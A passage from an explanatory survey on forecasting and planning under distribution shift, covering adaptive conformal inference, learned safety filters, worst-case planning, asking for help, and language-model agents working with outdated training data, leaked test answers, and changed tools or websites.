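The method doesn't work directly for most neural networks, which have no such shortcut. It also depends on the window's length, which was 250 observations in these tests. If the shop's agent switched to a mean of 140 while its window still contained many days from before the shift, the recalculated errors for those days would be about 20 units, and the interval would be too wide.

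The method has the same long-run guarantee as ordinary ACI. The paper appears to contain a slip that matters to developers implementing the method. It makes the interval empty when the level is below 0 and unlimited when the level is above 1, but the guarantee needs the reverse.

### The cost of a strict guarantee

ACI's guarantee has a drawback when conditions are stable, because every hit or miss still moves the interval. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) compare methods like ACI with an ideal method that always has exactly the right coverage, given the past. They count *disagreements*, outcomes that fall in one method's set but not the other's.

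Their constraint requires the miss rate after T steps to be within κ/T^β of the target, whatever the data. A larger β makes the constraint stricter. If the data are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, the smallest number of disagreements that any method can guarantee grows in proportion to T^(1/2) or T^β, whichever is larger. The constraint therefore doesn't raise the growth rate if β is at most 1/2, because learning the right interval from data already produces on the order of T^(1/2) disagreements. ACI with shrinking step sizes meets the same constraint, but its disagreements grow in proportion to T^((1+β)/2).

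For 10,000 steps, these formulas give the following figures, with all constant factors set to 1.

| β | Permitted deviation in the number of misses | Fewest disagreements | Disagreements with ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 631 | 100 | 398 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 16 | 631 | 2,512 |

The constraint becomes harmful above one half because the number of misses varies by chance even when the intervals are perfect. Over 10,000 steps, that number has a standard deviation of 30 for perfect 90 per cent intervals. A rule that permits a deviation of only 16 must keep changing intervals that were right.

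The method that achieves the lowest growth rate uses ordinary conformal prediction until one more miss or hit would break the constraint. It then outputs a set containing every possible outcome to avoid a miss, or an empty set to avoid a hit. Neither set helps a planner, so a method can meet a coverage target exactly without providing useful information. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative when the distribution drifts. Their ACI results also assume a fixed scoring rule and a version of ACI that adjusts the width directly instead of the level.

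### Safety filters

Planners for robots and vehicles can use the same tools to decide when to stop trusting a model. A *safety filter* checks each action from the agent's usual policy and substitutes one from a safer policy if the check fails. Many filters rely on a safety value, the smallest safety margin the agent would have from then on if it acted as safely as possible. For a car, the margin might be the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a negative value would mean a collision is unavoidable. A safety value learned from data may be wrong in situations that were rare in training.

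*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) introduces ACoFi, which adds adaptive conformal inference (ACI) to a learned safety filter. After each step, ACoFi uses the new observation to calculate how much it overestimated the safety of the last action. ACI uses these overestimates to set an extra margin that a proposed action must meet before the filter allows it.

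One of their tests was CarGoal, a Safety Gymnasium benchmark task in which a simulated car must reach a series of goals without hitting obstacles. The physics stayed the same, but the filter itself probably took the car into situations missing from the training data. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Method | Steps with an unsafe learned value | Steps under the safe policy | Goals reached |
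|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Filter with a fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, target miss rate 0.4 | 44 | 416 | 1.3 |
| ACoFi, target miss rate 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

ACoFi took far fewer steps in states with an unsafe value than the fixed filter did, and reached a similar number of goals. But with either filter, the car reached only about a fifth as many goals as it did without one.

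ACoFi guarantees that, in the long run, its lower bounds on the learned safety value will hold for at least the target share of steps. It doesn't guarantee that the learned value accurately reflects real obstacles, or that the remaining steps are harmless. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft.

They also tested ACoFi on a simpler car whose speed varied at random at every step, between zero and twice its usual value. The average speed stayed the same, so the variance rose without a location shift. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tried a more systematic change, a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. With ACoFi, the car hit an obstacle. ACoFi compares two learned safety values, and both came from a world model trained without the slippery zone. The values agreed closely enough that the measured overestimate stayed at zero for several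 steps. A filter based on disagreement among several predictors also failed, because all the predictors were wrong in the same way.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's error directly, as the distance between the code it predicted and the code of the image that followed. Their filter then works in three steps:

1. ACI turns the record of these errors into a radius.
2. The filter searches the codes within that radius of the next prediction for the one with the lowest safety value.
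3. If that value is too low, the safe policy takes over.

In the slippery zone, prediction errors rose at once, and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal also tested a physical robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received outdated camera images, their filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the next best method. The arm was replaying recorded movements, however, so this test doesn't show whether an ordinary policy could resume its task after the filter intervened. In simulation it often couldn't, and the number of unfinished tasks rose. Another filter, which treated every unfamiliar state as unsafe, had even fewer failures after the simulated shifts but often left the robot stuck.

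Cao and Bansal limit the radius, because codes far from the prediction may not correspond to anything physically possible. With their settings for the physical arm, they prove that, with a probability of at least 75 per cent, the model's error exceeds the radius on at most

45 per cent + 17/(number of steps)

of the steps, where 17 divided by the number of steps is a fraction. The arm takes 15 steps a second, so the limit over ten seconds is about 56 per cent. The theorem also requires the new run to be exchangeable with earlier calibration runs. ACI alone doesn't need this assumption, but the limit on the radius brings it back. A shift can violate it, and so can the filter's own rescue manoeuvres. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method offers no formal guarantee of safety and responds only after errors appear.

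### Worst cases and shorter plans

A planner can also use *worst-case planning*, which means considering several complete models, finding each plan's highest cost under any of them, and choosing the plan for which that cost is lowest. Suppose demand at the shop rises from 100 to 120 for one day. The shop can't tell whether a coach party or a lasting shift caused the rise, so it considers two possible averages for tomorrow's demand, 110 and 130. Each lost sale costs 3 pounds and each unsold unit costs 1 pound. Ignoring noise, the costs are as follows.

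| Stock for tomorrow | Cost if demand is 110 | Cost if demand is 130 | Average cost if a shift has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0 | 60 | 6 |
| 125 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 130 | 20 | 0 | 18 |

The worst-case plan is to stock 125 units, which limits the loss to 15 pounds. If the chance of a shift is only 10 per cent, this plan costs 9 pounds a day more on average than stocking 110. A planner with reliable probabilities never does worse on average than the worst-case planner, but reliable probabilities are hard to obtain after a break.

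The result also depends heavily on which models the planner includes. If it adds a model in which demand jumps to 180 tomorrow, the worst-case stock rises to 162.5 units, 52.5 of which remain unsold if there was only a coach party. If the planner leaves that model out and demand does reach 180, it loses 165 pounds.

A shorter planning horizon reduces the damage without requiring a list of models. The shop's uncorrected forecasts are 20 units too low for tomorrow but 35 too low for three days ahead. Even with intercept correction at every step, the 90 per cent interval grows from 11.6 to 17.2 units either side. However, a short plan ignores later consequences. Suppose a price cut adds 10 units to today's sales, but customers would have bought 6 of them later in the week anyway. A one-day plan counts a gain of 10 units when the real gain is 4. A short horizon is also impractical if the supplier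 needs several days' notice.

### Falling back and asking for help

Sometimes the cautious choice is to abandon the plan. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that developers can't prepare an agent for every shift, because training data leave some questions open. A coffee-making robot trained only on empty worktops can't know whether breaking a vase matters. He proposes that agents learn to recognise unfamiliar situations, then ask a person for help or take a safe fallback action.

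Trial and error isn't enough when some mistakes can't be undone. In Plaut's simplest example, one action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever. An agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and a wrong choice is permanent. Any guarantee of good performance therefore needs a further assumption.

One possibility is a mentor who shows the agent what to do when it asks. Plaut and his colleagues proved that the agent's average shortfall in reward compared with the mentor and its rate of asking can both approach zero as the run gets longer. For instance, an agent that asked 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million would have reduced its overall rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The theorem assumes that what the agent learns in one situation applies to similar ones, and that it can measure similarity perfectly. Plaut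 calls the second assumption unrealistic.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) shows that such theorems need restrictions, because without them an agent whose rate of asking for help falls to zero can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case. The paper's positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a sufficiently simple class that the agent knows. For some classes, the inputs must also be spread out enough that an adversary can't concentrate them where the agent is weakest.

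These results compare the agent with its mentor, so asking helps little if the mentor is equally surprised by the shift. In the shop, though, the manager may know that a competitor has closed, which the sales records don't show. Help also takes people's time and may come too late. If many agents face the same shift, they may all ask at once.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent without a mentor. At each step, the agent either commits to its trained policy or abstains and earns nothing. The trained policy earns a positive reward in the most familiar situation, and its reward can change by only a limited amount per unit of distance from that situation. Suppose it earns 10 pounds there and the limit is 2 pounds per unit. At a distance of 4, committing earns at least 2 pounds, but at a distance of 20 it could lose 30 pounds. The agent can therefore explore nearby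 situations without losing much, and should abstain in distant ones.

Liaw and Plaut proved that the average shortfall from the best possible choices approaches zero if the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. This distribution may differ from the one in training, so the theorem covers a shift present from the first day of use, but not one that arrives later. If every situation is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can succeed, because there is no safe place to start exploring. An overly cautious agent may also keep abstaining where its policy would have worked, because it doesn't learn what reward it would have received by committing.

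The fallback must also be safe under the new conditions. Always stocking 100 units was a reasonable fallback for the shop before the shift, but afterwards the shop would lose about 40 sales a day by doing so.

All of this depends on recognising unfamiliar situations, which is difficult in practice. Plaut describes tests in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end wall. They then let the agent hand over control to a mentor for the rest of the level. Several elaborate methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random. Two simple rules did best, though only moderately well. Under the first, the agent asked for help when its most probable action had a low probability. Under the second, it asked with a fixed probability at every step. The second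 rule in effect makes the agent ask when a level takes too long, and it worked only because running to the wrong place did no harm in this game.

Quitting a task can be a useful fallback for language-model agents. Plaut and his colleagues gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks involving software tools, with and without instructions to quit in risky situations. Detailed instructions to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered the average helpfulness score by only 0.03. Another language model assigned the scores, and the researchers didn't test a prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement.

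## Language-model agents after their training cutoff

A language-model agent draws on knowledge from its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they reflect data only up to a date called the training cutoff. Anything newer has to reach the agent through its context, the text it receives while working. The context can include retrieved documents, notes from earlier tasks (the agent's memory), and descriptions and results of software tools.

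*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) lists developers' stated training cutoffs for several recent models. Claude Opus 4.7's is early 2025 and GPT-5.5's is late 2024, so by September 2026 both models' training data was at least 20 months out of date.

### What retrieval can repair

Suppose the shop's forecasts come from a language model whose training data described demand of about 100 units a day, and the mean has since risen to 140. Retrieving today's sales report corrects the model's outdated figure for current sales. But if the model still uses 100 as the normal level and assumes that half of today's excess over it will disappear, it forecasts 120 for tomorrow, as the shop's first agent did. To correct this old base rate, the agent would have to retrieve several weeks of sales and give them more weight than its training data.

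*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models with newer weights will do better on questions that depend on recent trends, even without a search. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect.

Retrieved news can also make forecasts worse. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested models on questions about events after their cutoffs and found that added news helped in some subject areas and hurt in others. The models sometimes gave too much weight to rumours or the latest reports.

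### Accuracy from 2020 to 2024

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) measured how language models' forecasting accuracy changes over time. Its benchmark, Daily Oracle, uses language models to turn each day's news into questions about what would happen. The study used 16,783 true-or-false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions on events from January 2020 to December 2024.

Eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, first answered the questions without being given any articles. Over the period, their average accuracy fell from 64.7 to 50.7 per cent on true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50 per cent, and from 58.3 to 51.7 per cent on multiple-choice questions with four options. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy for the five models with known cutoffs. The last two columns show the average relative change from one year to the next.

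| Model | Cutoff | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | Change before cutoff | Change after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9% | 74.3% | 61.8% | −6.3% | −11.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6% | 66.8% | 51.6% | −4.2% | −18.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 52.4% | 50.7% | 47.0% | −2.2% | −1.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3% | 44.4% | 43.1% | +0.1% | −0.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | 47.9% | 46.8% | 43.3% | −4.5% | −4.1% |

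Accuracy can drop at the cutoff because a model may remember earlier outcomes but has to forecast later ones, so the drop doesn't show that its forecasts get worse with age. If they did, accuracy should keep falling long after the cutoff. GPT-3.5 has the longest record, and its multiple-choice accuracy was almost the same in 2024 as in 2022. Across both types of question, the decline was steeper after the cutoff in only six of ten cases.

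The researchers then gave each model five news articles per question, chosen by a keyword search. All the articles were published before the outcome, and in some tests before an earlier date. Mixtral 8x7B did better with more recent articles, partly because it refused fewer questions. Its accuracy dropped for events just after the last date it could retrieve news from. Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with articles from before its training cutoff than with none. In both cases, the long-term decline remained.

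Most models did worse on later questions even when given the article that contained the answer, although the best accuracy was then about 90 per cent. Dai, Teehan and Ren infer that the models' internal representations were out of date, and recommend continued training. But the later questions may also have been harder or less clear, for example because the researchers switched to newer models for writing them in October 2024. Simple retrieval therefore didn't remove the decline, but the study doesn't establish how much of it came from old weights.

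### How outcomes leak into tests

Testing on past events gives quick results, but the answers may already be in the model's training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) separates questions that resolved before the training cutoff from those that resolved after it, because only the later questions reliably require a forecast.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows about an outcome doesn't make it perform like a model that lacks that knowledge. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 477 questions and found that a performance gap of 52 per cent remained between models told to ignore the outcome and models that didn't know it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help, even when the written reasoning never mentioned later events.

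Search engines can leak outcomes too. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked Google results for 393 questions, using a filter meant to exclude pages from after the forecast date. For 71 per cent of the questions, at least one page contained important information from after that date, and for 41 per cent, at least one page revealed the answer. Some pages had been updated since their stated date, and others displayed links to newer stories.

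These leaks made the forecasts look much more accurate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Always forecasting 50 per cent gives 0.25. The score was 0.24 with leak-free documents and 0.10 with documents that revealed or strongly hinted at the answer.

Choosing test questions by when they resolved can give away the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a test that used only questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. It could have resolved that early only if the answer was yes.

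Live tests avoid all three kinds of leak by asking about events that haven't happened yet, but researchers have to wait for the outcomes.

### Human and AI forecasters in 2026

The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported in February 2026 that professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems, but projected that AI might overtake them by mid-2027. In several results since then, AI systems have matched or outperformed strong human forecasters.

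ForecastBench is a live benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and others are about data series such as share prices. In April, superforecasters still led the best AI system on market questions, scoring 80.3 points to its 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026).

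By July, AI systems had nearly closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall and ranked above them on market questions. A test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so a difference at least this large would often occur by chance if the two were equally accurate. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 0.14 to 0.16. None of these results proves that a system was as accurate as the superforecasters.

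The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, and the Institute extrapolates from those results. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the Institute also acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The Institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

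Another weakness of the market questions is that entrants receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, by 11 August, 442 entrants had done worse than this price and none had reliably beaten it, after a correction for the number of entrants tested. An agent could therefore match the leaders by copying the price, without making its own forecast.

On 5 September, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that there were hundreds of entrants and that AI systems also came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written before the final result, described recent tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. Its author works with Preseen, a company that enters such tournaments.

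These results show that a system with old weights can still forecast well when it can gather current information. They don't show how well AI forecasters cope with breaks, because the Institute did not report separate scores for questions affected by a break, and a ranking over a whole season can hide a few weeks of bad forecasts. Researchers could test this on the data-series questions by identifying level shifts afterwards and comparing errors before and after them.

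A planner also needs to forecast what will happen if it takes a given action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions (how likely one event is if another happens) than on ordinary ones. Even a correct answer to a conditional question may reflect a correlation rather than a causal effect, as with the manager who cut prices only before holidays.

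### When tools and websites change

An agent may know the latest facts and still use a tool in an outdated way, because tools change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 515 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to software. Developers had changed or withdrawn 54.6 per cent of the servers' original tools by the latest version.

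The researchers then had a language model alter 123 such servers in ways that resembled real updates, and tested 12 models on 201 tasks. After five rounds of changes, the average task score, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 7.23 to 6.24 for GPT-5.4 and from 7.15 to 6.77 for Claude Opus 4.6. New tools and changed descriptions did the most harm, while removing redundant tools did little. In one task, a new description included an instruction to look up station codes before searching for trains. The agent then searched only one pair of stations and missed trains it had previously found by searching by city.

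These agents could read the current tool descriptions and had no experience with the old tools, so the drop in scores isn't evidence that they were following old habits. The tasks may have suited the original tools better. Scores were also lower with real older versions of some servers than with current ones.

*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) tested the effect of old habits more directly. Agents carried out 180 tasks on GitLab, a website for managing software projects, and stored what they had learned. The researchers then moved the tasks from version 15.7 to 18.9. Some agents started without memories and built new ones on the new version, while others kept their old memories and couldn't update them. The table also includes GPT-5.4's results from *MCPEvol-Bench*. The figures for GitLab 15.7 come from the main benchmark run.

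| Agent | Before the change | After, without updating | After, with adaptation or a fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, changed tools | 7.23 | 6.24 | 6.71 (memory added) |
| Agent Workflow Memory, GitLab | 40.0% | 34.4% | 48.9% (fresh start) |
| ReasoningBank, GitLab | 45.2% | 38.9% | 50.0% (fresh start) |
| SKILL.nb, GitLab | 54.4% | 61.7% | 61.1% (fresh start) |

The new version of GitLab was easier for agents that started afresh, but the first two methods did worse on it with old memories than they had on the old version. Those memories often contained outdated details, such as button identifiers that had since changed. Comparing these results with a fresh start somewhat exaggerates the harm from old memories, because agents that started afresh could also learn from one task to the next. A comparison with an agent that had no memory at all would also have been useful.

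SKILL.nb avoided the loss by storing each step in up to three forms: program code, written instructions and a short statement of the step's purpose. It checks the page before and after each step. If the code no longer works, the agent tries the instructions, and if those fail, it works from the purpose alone. So an agent can keep the plan "open the list of issues" even after the button that opens the list has moved.

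According to *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026), how agents adapt to changed tools when their memory still reflects the old interface is untested. The GitLab experiment comes close to testing this, but it concerns a website and doesn't include a user's personal history.

Agents can also keep repeating an action that doesn't work. In *StressWeb* (2026), 58.4 per cent of runs on unaltered websites contained two identical actions in a row. Under the two "remap" settings, the share was about 96 per cent.

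### Updating an agent's skills

If stored skills go out of date, a developer can keep them, rebuild them or edit only the affected ones. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared these options over six versions of a large tool collection. The benchmark has 1,588 tasks, including 397 for testing. The table gives average success rates for agents that began with the same skill library.

| Model | Library kept unchanged | Library rebuilt for each version | Affected skills edited |
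|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.9% | 34.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.6% | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Editing was slightly better than the alternatives and used 30 to 40 per cent fewer tokens (units of text) than rebuilding. Editing is part of Qiao and colleagues' system STEWARD, which records the tools each skill needs. When a tool disappears, STEWARD deactivates the skills that need it but keeps them in case the tool returns. The gains were only one to three points, and even the strongest model or agent software tested completed only 42.3 per cent of the tasks.

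Some changes cause no errors. If a new tool does in one step what used to take three, an agent that uses the old method still succeeds and has no reason to look for a better one. The same problem arises when a price cut has become more effective but an agent hasn't tried it. On tasks that had become easier, STEWARD scored about 4 percentage points higher than the best competing method on a measure of success and efficiency.

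Exploring a website before starting a task can help an agent learn how the site works. In *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025), GPT-4.1 explored each environment for ten episodes. The researchers summarised what each action had done and gave the agent this list, which improved its performance. This tests adaptation to an unfamiliar environment rather than to one that changes during use.

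### Noticing a hidden change

In each of 256 test episodes in *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), an agent chose among four actions in a field such as finance or healthcare. A hidden rule determined which action was best. Partway through, the rule changed without the agent being told. One relevant factor stopped mattering and another took its place, while the effect of a third reversed. Agents could try out cases of their own at any time.

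The table shows the three best of eight models. Decision scores run from 0 for random choices to 100 for the best possible choices. The recognition score measures how accurately the agent identified what had changed, and a perfect answer scores 100.

| Model | Decision score | Recognition of the change | Cases tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 63.7 | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 47.6 | 99 |
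| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 44.5 | 113 |

Without the rule change, decision scores were 6.2 points higher on average and 14.7 points higher for DeepSeek. GPT-6 Sol's score barely changed, so its main difficulty was learning the rule in the first place. Trying more cases didn't guarantee a better score.

The test made changes harder to notice than they might be in practice. Agents could see their past scores, but the researchers removed the cases and decisions that had produced them. Leaving these in the context raised scores by 9.4 points on average. A developer could likewise give an agent a complete record of its decisions and their results.

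### Showing a model its forecast errors

None of these experiments measures the effect of an intercept correction on a language model's forecasts. The past scores given to agents in *AdaExploreBench* come closest, but they measure how well an agent acted, not whether its forecasts were too high or too low. A direct test would give two groups of agents the same news, show only one group its recent forecast errors, and compare the groups' forecasts after a break.

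A single error would be much less informative for yes-or-no questions than for the shop's daily sales. Suppose a model puts the chance of a late delivery at 20 per cent, as in its training data, but deliveries are now late 40 per cent of the time. If delays are independent, the model's expected Brier score is

0.4 × 0.6 + (0.4 − 0.2)² = 0.28.

Adding the average error from the last n deliveries removes the bias but adds noise, which gives

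0.24 + 0.24/n.

The score worsens to 0.48 with one delivery, returns to 0.28 with six, and improves to 0.25 with 24. The correction therefore needs more than six similar outcomes to help. A shop with daily deliveries would collect that many within a week or so, but an agent that forecasts elections could wait years.
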